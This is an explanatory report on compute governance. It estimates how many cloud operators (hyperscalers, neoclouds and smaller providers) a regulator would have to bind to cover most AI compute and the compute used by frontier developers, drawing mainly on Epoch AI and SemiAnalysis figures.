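# How Many Cloud Providers a Compute Regulator Must Reach: Hyperscalers, Neoclouds and Size Cutoffs

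## Who rents out AI computing power and why regulators want to reach them

Compute is the computing power on which developers train and run AI models. It comes from specialised chips, and many developers rent time on these chips from other companies instead of owning them. A government that wants to oversee AI can write rules for the developers, but it can also write rules for the companies that run the chips. If it regulates those companies, it has to decide which of them the rules will bind. A few very large companies run most of the chips, dozens of smaller firms run many of the rest, and the remaining firms are hard to count.

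### Chips, clusters and renting

An AI chip, also called an AI accelerator, is a processor built to do huge numbers of simple multiplications and additions at once. The usual reference point is Nvidia's H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) released in 2022. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, counts the H100's generation among the chips that still power some of America's largest AI data centers. A node is a single computer, in this case a server holding four or eight H100s. Nodes wired together to share one job form a cluster, and a data center is the building that houses clusters and supplies them with electricity, cooling and network connections. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) puts the clusters behind the leading models of the time at thousands to tens of thousands of chips. Training a large model required all those chips to be in one place.

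Few developers want to pay for such a building up front, so most rent. They usually rent through infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which the operator assigns nodes to a customer, the customer loads its own software and data, and the operator bills for the chip-hours used. Terms vary widely. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 Specs*, a vendor page, advertises H100s by the minute with no contract, while EdgeIR's *Meta locks in up to $27B AI capacity deal with Nebius* describes an agreement that includes up to $15 billion of capacity over five years. Nebius plans to offer spare capacity to other customers, and Meta will buy whatever they don't take.

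Even OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the best-known AI developers, own very little of the compute they use, according to an early 2026 account by the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google.

### The kinds of operator

A compute operator is any company that runs AI chips for its own or others' use. The largest are the hyperscalers: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which together own most of the world's AI compute. Amazon, for example, rents chips to Anthropic and many other customers, and also uses chips for its own models and products.

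Neoclouds are newer companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. The largest, CoreWeave, had 850 megawatts of active data centers at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. It has grown quickly since. Its third-quarter revenue was $3.66 billion and its backlog was about $132.5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). Epoch AI also names Nebius, Nscale and Lambda, and estimates there are at least dozens more.

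Another group is regional and state-backed clouds, such as the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, through which the EU and its partner countries pay for shared supercomputers. Nvidia uses the term "sovereign AI" for compute projects that governments outside the US support or facilitate, and these made up around 15% of its AI sales in 2025. Epoch AI finds that companies rather than states own most of these projects, so a rule that exempted government-owned machines would still cover most of them. Many could equally be classed as neoclouds.

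A reseller sells access to capacity that another company operates. Microsoft does this when it resells compute from neoclouds to its own customers, so a customer's work may run on machines owned by a company the customer has no contract with. A GPU marketplace matches many small owners of chips with renters. On Vast.ai, for instance, people and small firms rent out their own machines by the hour.

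Meta has long been the standard example of a company that runs chips only for itself, but that description may be going out of date. In July 2026 Bloomberg reported that Meta was building a business to sell spare compute. CoreWeave's shares fell almost 14% in a day on the news and Nebius's fell 17%, according to Axios' *Meta stock soars as Mark Zuckerberg explores cloud business* (2026). Meta had not launched a public service at that point, as eWeek's *Meta AI Compute Plans Raise Big Cloud Questions* pointed out. SpaceX has already started renting out chips originally bought for its AI company xAI, and The Decoder's *Meta follows SpaceX's playbook and builds a cloud business* puts the deals at $1.25 billion a month from Anthropic and $920 million a month from Google.

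One company can fit several of these descriptions and can move between them within a year. A rule that applied only to "cloud companies" would have missed SpaceX's chips until SpaceX found a customer to rent them. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) left open whether its scheme should cover large companies that use compute internally. A few months later, Heim and colleagues included such companies, because otherwise a large developer could escape the rules by calling its usage internal. They also chose the legal entity that owns and operates data centers, rather than the individual building, as the unit to regulate, and they excluded services that offer only ready-made AI models.

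### The units

Rules and estimates in this field use several units that are easy to confuse. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the size of a training run is the number of FLOP it uses. A machine's speed is the number of operations it can do each second, written FLOP/s.

A chip's speed depends on how many bits it uses to store each number. NVIDIA lists the H100 at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, but that figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips part of the arithmetic because many of the numbers are zero. Without it, the speed is half as high, about 1,979 trillion, and this "dense" figure is the one to use.

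An H100-equivalent (H100e) is a unit of computing power equal to the peak speed of one H100 chip. To convert other chips to H100e, Epoch AI divides each chip's dense 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100e.

US export law has its own measure, total processing performance (TPP). It is the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. For an H100:

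1,979 × 8 = 15,832

At 16 bits the H100 runs half as fast as at 8 bits, about 989.5 trillion operations per second, and 989.5 × 16 gives the same TPP, 15,832. Multiplying by bit length makes the two speeds comparable. TPP comes from the technical notes to export-control entry 3A090, which the Commerce Department rewrote in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Federal Register, 2023). Under the regulation text on CustomsMobile, exporters must add up the TPP of every chip in a shipment.

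Companies often describe their data centers by electrical power, in megawatts. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and Epoch AI estimates that servers, cooling and the rest of the building roughly double that. This makes about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, or about 700 H100s per megawatt. At that rate, CoreWeave's 850 megawatts would supply about 600,000 H100s. The conversion is rough because newer chips do more work per watt, so the same building filled with them would hold more H100e.

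| | One H100 | Cluster of 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed (8-bit, dense) | 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s | 1.979 × 10^19 FLOP/s |
| Work in a day at peak speed | 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP | 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| H100e | 1 | 10,000 |
| TPP | 15,832 | 158,320,000 |
| Power drawn by the chips | 0.7 kW | 7 MW |
| Power drawn by the whole site | about 1.4 kW | about 14 MW |

### Why regulate the operator

Governments already control AI chips as goods, mostly through export licences, but a chip is hard to follow after it is sold. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023) compared exported chips with rented compute for the US Commerce Department. A government can control the first destination of an exported chip, but it has little say over who gets it next and cannot see what the owner does with it. A company that rents out compute knows how much each customer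 uses, because it has to bill for it, and can cut the customer off at any time.

Renting can also get around export controls, because a Chinese company that cannot buy a restricted chip may be able to rent one in a third country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS (2026), gave this as its reason for issuing a rule on remote access in November 2026. The rule took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires licences for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China and certain other countries.

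Before an operator can refuse anyone, it has to know who its customers are. Banks developed know-your-customer (KYC) checks to establish who is behind an account, and Egan and Heim proposed applying them to compute. Operators would verify the identity of customers above a high threshold of use, watch for fraud, keep records, and report customers who match a high-risk profile set by the government. The threshold would spare ordinary customers who rent a few chips. When Egan and Heim wrote, US cloud companies had no duty to verify a customer's identity before providing advanced AI compute. The Commerce Department proposed such a duty for foreign customers in 2024. A narrower version is now in force under a January rule in the Federal Register (2026), which makes some chip exports to China depend on the recipient running "rigorous" KYC checks against unauthorized remote access.

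Identification is only part of what an operator could do. Heim and colleagues set out four roles, modelled on industries where private companies already do some of a regulator's work. Airlines, for example, check passengers' identities, keep records and sometimes refuse boarding.

Securing means protecting AI models, and the data and designs behind them, from theft and attack. For example, a regulator could require providers to isolate each customer's work, so that a thief with one account cannot reach another customer's model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model). Heim and colleagues thought ordinary security measures were enough against opportunistic attackers if customers also took precautions, but not against expert and persistent ones.

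A record-keeping duty could require providers to store each large customer's verified identity and compute usage, and to produce these records when a regulator lawfully requests them. This is the easiest of the four duties to impose, because billing departments hold most of the data. The records would help investigators trace a harmful system back to its developer after an incident, and a government could add them up to measure how much compute its AI industry uses.

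Verification is more work for the operator than filing information, because the operator has to check it. If the law required developers to notify the government before training a model above a certain size, the operator might have to compare a customer's declared plans with the chip-hours the customer used and flag any mismatch. Heim and colleagues judged that operators could probably recognise a large training run and estimate its size from data they already collect. But operators could not check what data a customer trained on without looking at the customer's code and data, which customers have good reason to refuse.

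Enforcement means acting on a violation, most simply by suspending the account of a developer that lacks a required licence. Cloud providers can do this easily, and already do it to customers who break their terms of service. In 2024, they could block a single model without suspending the whole account only if they inspected the customer's code.

Heim and colleagues offered this as a concept for debate, not a finished policy. Part of its appeal was that a regulator could watch a whole industry through a short list of firms, because one operator serves many AI companies and far fewer operators can support frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) than there are banks. The comparison is fair but imprecise. Banks number in the thousands, so the list could contain five operators or five hundred.

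The number of operators a rule covers matters because these duties apply only to those operators. Isolation rules protect only the models on a covered operator's machines, and a suspended customer can open an account with a company the rule does not cover. A developer can also get around verification by splitting its work among several operators so that none of them sees a large customer. Heim and colleagues wanted common reporting standards across operators for this reason, but such standards do not help if an operator has no duty to report.

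Coverage is the share of compute held by the operators a rule binds. The size cutoff is the amount of compute, power, revenue or staff below which the rule does not apply. A rule can achieve high coverage fairly easily because a few companies own so much of the compute, but a high figure can be misleading. The 10,000-chip cluster in the table would need about 14 megawatts, less than 2% of what CoreWeave alone had running at the end of 2025, so leaving it out would barely change any coverage figure. Yet at peak speed it could perform 10^26 operations in about 58 days, though in practice it would take a few times as long. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in 2023 and revoked by President Trump in 2025, required reporting for training runs above 10^26 operations. A regulator therefore has to consider which operators it must bind as well as how many, because the company that matters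 for a given risk may be much smaller than the largest providers.

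## Measuring how much compute the largest owners hold

To find out how much compute a rule would reach, a regulator can rank the operators from largest to smallest and add up their shares. Call the largest operator's share of the world's compute s1, the next one's s2, and so on. A rule that binds the n largest operators then has a coverage of

C(n) = s1 + s2 + ... + sn

Operators are added in order of size, starting with the largest, so each one raises coverage by no more than the one before it. A regulator can use the formula to find the coverage for a given number of companies, n, or the smallest n that meets a coverage target.

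### The coverage curve at the end of 2025

The shares are estimates because most owners don't publish chip counts. Epoch AI tracks who owns the chips made by Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon, and estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had around 5 million H100e, roughly a quarter of the total, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). All Chinese companies together had just over 5%.

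The table below presents these shares as a curve. It uses a world total of about 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The figures for CoreWeave, probably the sixth-largest owner, and for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, come from Epoch AI's notes on its methods.

| Operators bound | Compute added (H100e) | Share added | Coverage |
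|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 million | 25% | 25% |
| + Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 9.2 million | 46% | 71% |
| + CoreWeave | 0.85 million | 4% | 75% |
| + xAI | 0.55 million | 3% | 78% |

A regulator that reaches five companies covers 71% of compute, and the next two together add only seven points. Adding the 12 points needed to reach 90% would take at least five more companies if no remaining operator is larger than xAI, or twenty more if they are all the size of Tesla, which reported 120,000 H100e in September 2025.

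The real number is probably even higher. CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the US and Europe combined. If that's right, adding all 15 would expand the list from 7 companies to 22 and raise coverage to about 82% at most.

The five hyperscalers own around 60% of Nvidia's chips. Their overall share is higher, mainly because Google and Amazon also design their own chips. Google's chips, called TPUs, amount to about 3.7 million H100e, nearly a fifth of the world total.

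### How Epoch AI counts the chips

Epoch AI estimates how much compute each owner holds mostly from financial data. It first estimates how many chips each maker sold, using the maker's revenue, average prices and any sales volumes the companies have disclosed. It then divides those chips among owners.

For Nvidia, the starting point is what the company tells investors about its customers. Through most of 2025 Nvidia attributed about half of its data-center revenue to "large cloud service providers", which Epoch AI takes to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. To split that revenue by company, Epoch AI uses estimates from financial analysts. For example, Bloomberg's analysts and the research firm Omdia put Meta at about 9.5% of Nvidia's total revenue in 2024. Data-center products made up 88% of that revenue, and Epoch AI assumes Meta bought nothing else, so Meta's share of data-center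 revenue was

9.5% ÷ 0.88 ≈ 11%

Epoch AI then checks the result against each company's capital spending. Meta's spending grew so fast in 2025 that a constant 11% share would imply Nvidia chips were a shrinking part of that spending, which is hard to believe during an AI buildout. Epoch AI therefore raised Meta's share to about 13%. It estimates Microsoft's share at 21%, Amazon's and Google's at about 9% each, and Oracle's at 7–8%.

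There is one more correction, because hyperscalers pay less per chip. If hyperscalers are a fraction h of the market and get a discount d, each dollar they spend buys more chips than the average price implies, by a factor of

(1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

If h is one half and the discount is 10%, the ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06. With a 5% discount, it is about 1.03. Epoch AI raises the hyperscalers' chip counts accordingly.

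Epoch AI uses different methods for other owners. It assigns all TPUs to Google and all Trainium chips to Amazon. For xAI, it estimates the capacity of the company's two large data centers in Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. For CoreWeave, it estimates the number of chips from electrical power. During 2024 CoreWeave added 197,000 GPUs and 290 megawatts, or 1,472 watts per GPU. Epoch AI adjusts that ratio for newer chips and estimates 781,000 H100e for the 850 megawatts running at the end of 2025. The rough rule of 700 H100s per megawatt gives only about 600,000. The table's higher figure for CoreWeave includes chips the company had bought but not yet installed.

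Many of these inputs are uncertain, so Epoch AI gives each one a range instead of a single value. It then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value from each range, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The median is the headline estimate, and the middle 90% of results give the error range. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives a range of 4.25 to 5.85 million H100e for Google's holdings and 1.87 to 2.84 million for Meta's.

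Estimates of the hyperscalers' share of compute are somewhat more reliable than the chip counts behind them. If Nvidia sold 10% more chips than Epoch AI estimates, both the hyperscalers' holdings and the world total go up, so the hyperscalers' share barely changes. Epoch AI makes a similar point about rankings, noting that the ranges for two companies' holdings can overlap even when it is fairly clear which company owns more.

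Epoch AI's past corrections also suggest how large the error might be. It originally put the five companies' share at about two-thirds. In April 2026 it found that it had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, once under Oracle and again under "Other", which inflated the world total by about 1 million H100e. Dividing the same 14.2 million H100e by 20 million instead of 21 million raises the share from 68% to 71%, so this mistake could account for most of the revision. A month earlier, Epoch AI had cut its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after Amazon disclosed its volumes. That removed roughly 0.7 million H100e, more than xAI's entire fleet. A regulator should probably treat 71% as "about 70%" and avoid any rule that depends on a difference of a few percentage points.

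### What the figures leave out

The biggest gap is the category "Other", which covers the roughly 17% of the world's compute, or 3.4 million H100e, outside the seven named companies and China. Epoch AI has no full breakdown of it. Neoclouds may own most of it, and the rest belongs to research laboratories, some of the state-backed projects, and businesses that buy their own chips. The category equals about 340 of the 10,000-chip clusters described earlier.

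Chip smuggling affects estimates of China's share of compute more than estimates of the hyperscalers' share. Epoch AI estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e reached mainland China in 2024 and 2025 in violation of US export controls. The upper end is four times the Nvidia compute that Chinese customers bought officially. Because Nvidia sold these chips, they are already in the world total, mostly under "Other". Counting them under China instead would raise China's share from about 5% to between 7% and 13% without changing the hyperscalers' share. This assumes, as Epoch AI does, that none of the smuggled chips were ones Nvidia had attributed to a hyperscaler.

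These figures also count rented compute as its owner's. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, is a customer of Oracle, and any Oracle chips it uses count as Oracle's. This is the right way to count for a rule that binds operators, but it makes the Chinese share a poor guide to how much compute Chinese companies can use.

Epoch AI's ownership estimates also don't show which country the chips are in. US hyperscalers often build abroad, so the 71% applies only to a government that can bind all five companies wherever they operate. A government that can regulate only data centers within its borders would need a separate count, and its curve could look very different.

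Installing servers takes weeks or months, so not all of these chips were running. Epoch AI estimates that 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were in operation. The figures also omit the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, though Epoch AI thinks these are few. Because H100e is a measure of peak speed, it works better for comparing chips used in training than for comparing chips that run finished models, where memory often matters more.

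### How far the numbers may have moved since

At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI's latest ownership share was still the one for the end of 2025. It had left out the first quarter of 2026 because the data weren't final. This eleven-month gap matters because the stock of compute is growing quickly. It roughly tripled in 2025, which means that chip makers sold about 13 million H100e that year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the growth in quarterly sales at about 2.5 times a year. If sales in 2026 follow that pace, they will add around 33 million H100e and bring the world total to about 53 million. More than 60% of that total would be newer than the ownership data.

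The five hyperscalers' current share therefore depends mostly on who bought chips in 2026. Their overall share would fall to about 64% if they bought 60% of the new compute, and rise to about 74% if they bought 75%.

The evidence is mixed on whether the largest owners' share is growing. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100e of them in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second. But Nvidia said that customers other than the hyperscalers led its growth in the quarter ending January 2026, when the five hyperscalers, now including Meta, accounted for slightly over half of its data-center revenue. SpaceX's two Colossus sites grew from about 0.55 million H100e at the end of 2025 to around 1.4 million by mid-2026.

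Google no longer owns all TPUs. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, reported that Google would sell TPU systems to outside customers and that Anthropic wanted at least a million TPUs. Broadcom has also arranged financing with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone for more than 20 gigawatts of compute for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. According to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*, the first $35 billion is for a one-gigawatt Anthropic deployment already under way. Epoch AI plans to revisit its practice of assigning every TPU to Google. Until it does, TPU shipment counts are an unreliable guide to Google's share.

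### Compute offered for rent

A regulator imposing a customer identification duty, for example, may care less about who owns chips than about where customers can rent them. Epoch AI doesn't publish rental market shares, but its other figures allow a rough calculation.

Meta can be excluded because it rented out no significant amount of compute at the end of 2025. Google said that about half of its machine-learning compute went to its cloud business, which would be 2.5 million H100e. That overstates what customers could rent, because it includes running Google's own Gemini models for business customers. Subtracting all of Google's and Meta's compute from the five companies' 14.2 million H100e leaves about 6.9 million for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. Nobody outside these companies knows how much of that they rent out, and the rented share of "Other" is not publicly known either.

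If Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle rented out all their compute and half of "Other" was for rent, the four hyperscalers would have about 79% of the rental market. If those three rented out only half and all of "Other" was for rent, the four would have about 58%. Both cases exclude Chinese owners. CoreWeave, which rents out nearly all its compute, would have 7–8% of this market, about twice its share of ownership. A short list of hyperscalers may therefore be considerably weaker for customer identification than the 71% suggests.

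Meta's place in this calculation may not last. In early 2026, Epoch AI listed it as a company without a cloud division. After the July report that Meta was building one, Dina (2026) wrote in *Zuckerberg*, an article for The Next Web, that Meta's chief executive had confirmed the company was exploring the sale of AI compute. In September, Epoch AI still wrote only that Meta "may begin selling" some capacity in 2026. On that evidence, Meta was not yet an established cloud provider, but a regulator shouldn't write a rule that assumes it never will be. A quarter of the compute Meta owned at the end of 2025 would be nearly 600,000 H100e, about three-quarters of what CoreWeave had running.

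### Compute used by frontier developers

If the aim is to oversee the most capable models, the relevant quantity is the compute their developers use. In September 2026 Epoch AI published estimates for five of the largest developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Compute counts as used here if it is running and available to the developer for research, training or serving its products, even if some of it sits idle. The quantities in the table below come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and most of the supplier information comes from its documentation.

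| Developer | Compute used, end of 2025 (H100e) | 90% range | Main operators, end of 2025 | Other operators and later deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave | Google (signed 2025), Amazon (signed 2026) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google | Google rents from SpaceX from October 2026 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google | SpaceX and CoreWeave (added 2026) |
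| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta | CoreWeave, Google, Oracle, Nebius |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX | Oracle |

The estimates vary in quality. OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converted to 1.74 million H100e using the mix of chips Nvidia was selling at the time. A separate method, based on OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion for the year, gave a similar figure of 1.64 million. For this method, Epoch AI estimated the rate of spending at year-end and divided it by the price of an H100e-hour times the 8,760 hours in a year.

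Anthropic's figure has a weaker source. It starts from 1.4 gigawatts, which OpenAI gave its own investors in a memo about a competitor. Epoch AI multiplies this power by about 865 H100e per megawatt to get 1.19 million H100e, and allows for a larger error. Some independent evidence supports the estimate. Amazon's campus for Anthropic in Indiana alone had about 470,000 H100e, and Anthropic rented many more chips from Amazon and Google elsewhere.

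To estimate Google DeepMind's compute, Epoch AI had to guess how Google divides its chips. It estimates that 69% of the 4.98 million H100e Google owned were running, half for the cloud business and half for Google's own use. DeepMind's models used perhaps 35% of the cloud half, and DeepMind used perhaps 57% of the internal half.

DeepMind's share = 0.50 × 0.35 + 0.50 × 0.57 = 0.46

4.98 million × 0.69 × 0.46 ≈ 1.58 million H100e

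DeepMind's range is so wide because it depends on the two guesses about its use. Meta has the same problem, because it also uses AI chips to choose the posts and advertisements people see, and it doesn't disclose how many it uses for this.

Estimates of a developer's compute also depend on whether they count what Microsoft, Amazon and Google use to run OpenAI's or Anthropic's models for their own cloud customers. Epoch AI includes this compute for Anthropic, which pays for it, and tries to exclude it for OpenAI, which doesn't. The choice could change either developer's total by 10–25%. It matters less for deciding which operators to regulate, because these three companies are already major suppliers.

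The medians for all five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100e, or between 38% and 51% of the compute running worldwide. The hyperscalers operated most of it, but about 0.55 million H100e was in SpaceX's Colossus data centers, and CoreWeave supplied some of OpenAI's compute. Even if CoreWeave's whole fleet had gone to OpenAI, that would be another 0.78 million. On these figures, the five hyperscalers operated between 78% and 91% of the compute these developers used.

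### How many operators it takes to reach all five developers

By this measure the hyperscalers look even more dominant than they do by ownership. But a rule that covered only those five companies would miss nearly all the compute of one frontier developer, SpaceXAI. The number of operators a regulator must regulate depends on how much of each developer's compute it wants to reach.

If any business relationship with a developer counts, a regulator needs to reach only two operators, Google and SpaceX. Google runs DeepMind's compute, rents compute to Anthropic, and has signed contracts with OpenAI and Meta. SpaceX adds SpaceXAI. But a contract may cover very little of the compute a developer uses. For example, Oracle rented xAI 20,000 H100s in 2024 to train Grok 2. If xAI kept that cluster, as Epoch AI thinks likely, a regulator with access only to Oracle's records would see about 3% of SpaceXAI's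 compute at the end of 2025.

A more useful standard is to bind at least one main supplier of each developer. This requires binding four operators: Google, Meta, SpaceX, and any one of Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. OpenAI could still train a model on machines the regulator can't see.

A regulator would have to bind seven companies to cover every main supplier: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and SpaceX. These are the same seven companies as in the coverage table, so a regulator who worked down the list of owners by size would have reached all five developers by the seventh company. The match is partly luck, because SpaceX was the smallest of the seven and its own AI lab was the only developer that depended on it.

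The list of seven has held up fairly well in 2026, even though the developers have signed with new suppliers. OpenAI added Amazon, and Anthropic added CoreWeave and SpaceX, all of which were already on the list. The one known exception is Meta's contract with Nebius, and adding Nebius would make eight. The list would grow again if OpenAI and Anthropic began to own and run large numbers of chips themselves, because the rule would then have to name them as operators too.

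A list built this way covers only the developers that have been studied. At least about half of the world's running compute went to other users, including smaller model developers and companies serving models that anyone can download. Some of the operators in "Other" could also host large training runs, since Meta used just 16,000 H100s to train Llama 3 405B, one of the largest known runs of its time.

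## Counting the smaller providers

Records are much less complete for owners outside the seven largest. Research firms' counts of the smaller providers range from "dozens" to more than 200, and few of these providers publish how many chips they run.

### Why the counts disagree

The longest list comes from SemiAnalysis, which rates GPU clouds for people who want to rent from them. Its staff test a provider's cluster for about five days, checking things such as security, networking and reliability, and interview customers. *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025) rated 84 providers and tracked 209, up from 124 tracked in October 2024 and 169 in March 2025. Some of the increase must come from new companies, but some probably comes from SemiAnalysis finding companies it had missed.

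The list includes hyperscalers, marketplaces and state-backed projects as well as neoclouds. Blocks and Files' *CoreWeave tops new GPU cloud rankings from SemiAnalysis* also mentions brokers and aggregators, which connect customers to other companies' machines. The article gives the March 2025 total as 131 companies instead of 169, so reported totals differ even for one firm's list.

*The rise of Neocloud in the AI landscape*, by the property-services company JLL, gives a similar number: about 190 operators, including CoreWeave, Nebius and Crusoe. RCR Wireless' *Neocloud segment sees five-year CAGR of 82%* reports JLL's count as 190 operators in addition to those three, which hardly changes the total. McKinsey's *The evolution of neoclouds and their next moves* counts more than 100 worldwide, but only 10 to 15 "at meaningful scale" in the United States.

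Narrower definitions of a neocloud give shorter lists of providers. *Neocloud GPU-as-a-service (GPUaaS) providers* (Attwood, 2025) defines a neocloud as a company that rents out GPUs but doesn't offer traditional cloud computing. Two of the 14 companies in the study don't meet that definition, because Vast.ai is a marketplace and Vultr also sells traditional cloud services. A rule that copied the definition would exempt Vultr, even though it rents out GPUs as its competitors do.

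Other definitions are too broad to help a compute regulator. Synergy Research Group's *Neoclouds Currently Growing by Over 200% per Year* (2025) includes AI software platforms and high-capacity data centers, and it ranks OpenAI as the largest neocloud, although OpenAI rents nearly all its chips. Synergy named 22 companies in all. ABI Research's *The State of Neocloud* (2025) counts 558 data centers for 2025, but one company can run many of them.

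SemiAnalysis's count of 209 providers is probably the best starting point for a regulator, because it is based on who rents out chips, whatever else they do. Removing Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle leaves 205. Some of these sell access to chips that others run, so the figure overcounts compute operators in that respect, but it also misses some, because one marketplace can have many small operators behind it. Companies such as Tesla that keep all their chips for themselves are also left out.

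### How much compute the smallest providers could hold

Most of the 205 providers on the list have little of the compute. In March 2025, SemiAnalysis expected the 26 providers in its first ratings to cover 90% of the GPU rental market, measured by number of GPUs. The 84 in the November edition covered 95%. Both groups include hyperscalers. Adding 58 providers therefore raised coverage by only about five percentage points, and the 125 that SemiAnalysis tracked but didn't rate shared the last 5%.

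The two earlier cases for the rental market imply a total of 10 to 12 million H100e at the end of 2025. Five percent of that is 500,000 to 600,000 H100e, or an average of 4,000 to 5,000 across the 125 providers. The true average is probably lower, because SemiAnalysis's percentage covers only GPUs and the 10 to 12 million includes chips that Google and Amazon designed. At most 60 of the 125 could have at least 10,000 H100e, and only if the other 65 had none.

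A rated provider may not have chips to rent. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Cloud Reviews* lists 26 providers as "unavailable", meaning they had not launched, had sold out, served only governments or were closed to testers for some other reason. One is Nscale, which has a very large contract with Microsoft. A regulator who looked only for clouds that anyone can sign up to would miss Nscale.

### Operators with published sizes

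Providers that do disclose their size use different units. CoreWeave reports electrical power, while others announce chip counts. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) collects public chip counts up to 1 July 2026 and separates deployed chips from those that companies are still installing or have only announced. All the chip counts in the table below come from this index.

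CoreWeave's power figure comes from Global Data Center Hub's *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (2026). SpaceX's figure is Epoch AI's estimate for the two Colossus sites. The figure for Core42, the cloud arm of the Emirati AI group G42, comes from *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?* (Nanos, Shan and Cheang, 2026) and covers only one site. The Nebius figure is the weakest because gmagazine reports it as a year-end target for connected power, and a site can have power before it has working chips.

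| Operator | Kind | Size | Status and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | Neocloud | Over 1.7 GW | Running, third quarter of 2026 |
| SpaceX | Newcomer | About 1.4 million H100e | Running, mid-2026 |
| Nebius | Neocloud | About 1 GW | Target for end of 2026 |
| Core42 | State-backed cloud | 70 MW in Buffalo, New York | April 2026 |
| Voltage Park | Neocloud | 24,000 Hopper chips | Deployed, July 2026 |
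| Mistral | French AI developer | 13,800 Blackwell chips | Deployed, July 2026 |
| Deutsche Telekom | German telecoms company | 10,000 Blackwell chips | Deployed, July 2026 |
| SoftBank | Japanese technology group | 4,000 Blackwell chips | Deployed, July 2026 |
| Naver | Korean internet company | 4,000 Blackwell chips | Deployed, July 2026 |
| E2E Networks | Indian cloud | 1,024 Blackwell chips | Deployed, July 2026 |
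| SK Telecom | Korean telecoms company | About 1,000 Blackwell chips | Deployed, July 2026 |
| HUMAIN | Saudi state-backed cloud | Up to 600,000 Blackwell chips | Planned |
| Nscale | Neocloud | 200,000 Blackwell chips, for Microsoft | Planned |
| IREN | Former bitcoin miner | 50,000 Blackwell chips | Announced order |

Hopper is the generation of Nvidia chips that includes the H100. Blackwell is the next generation, and each Blackwell chip is more than twice as fast, so Deutsche Telekom's 10,000 Blackwell chips roughly match Voltage Park's 24,000 Hopper chips.

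Provider sizes fall steeply after the first few in the table. The seven operators from Voltage Park down to SK Telecom have fewer than 60,000 chips together. Even if each Blackwell chip counts as 2.5 H100e, their total is about 110,000 H100e, or 3% of the 3.4 million that Epoch AI placed under "Other" at the end of 2025. Most of the compute in that category belongs to companies whose size isn't in the table, or to Nebius and Core42, whose chip counts are unclear.

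The planned projects could change the order completely, since HUMAIN's 600,000 chips would be worth about as much as SpaceX's two sites. But plans are a poor basis for a list of regulated companies. Of the chips Air Street Press tracked for the newest systems, which combine Blackwell chips with Nvidia's own processors, operators had deployed just under 5%, and about 80% had only been announced.

### Estimating CoreWeave's share

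CoreWeave is the one neocloud with enough public data for a reasonable estimate of its share. At the end of 2025 it had 850 megawatts running. At roughly 945 H100e per megawatt,

850 × 945 ≈ 0.8 million H100e

0.8 million ÷ 20 million ≈ 4% of the world total

The number of H100e per megawatt is the least certain input. Epoch AI's lower and higher estimates for CoreWeave imply about 919 and 1,000. The rough rule of 700 would cut the share to 3%, but 700 is probably too low because CoreWeave also owned many chips newer than the H100 by then.

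The calculation also divides running chips by all the chips ever sold, which understates CoreWeave's share. Its share of the 12 to 16 million H100e in operation would be 5% to 7%. These estimates could be too high if some of the 850 megawatts of "active" power was connected but not yet running servers.

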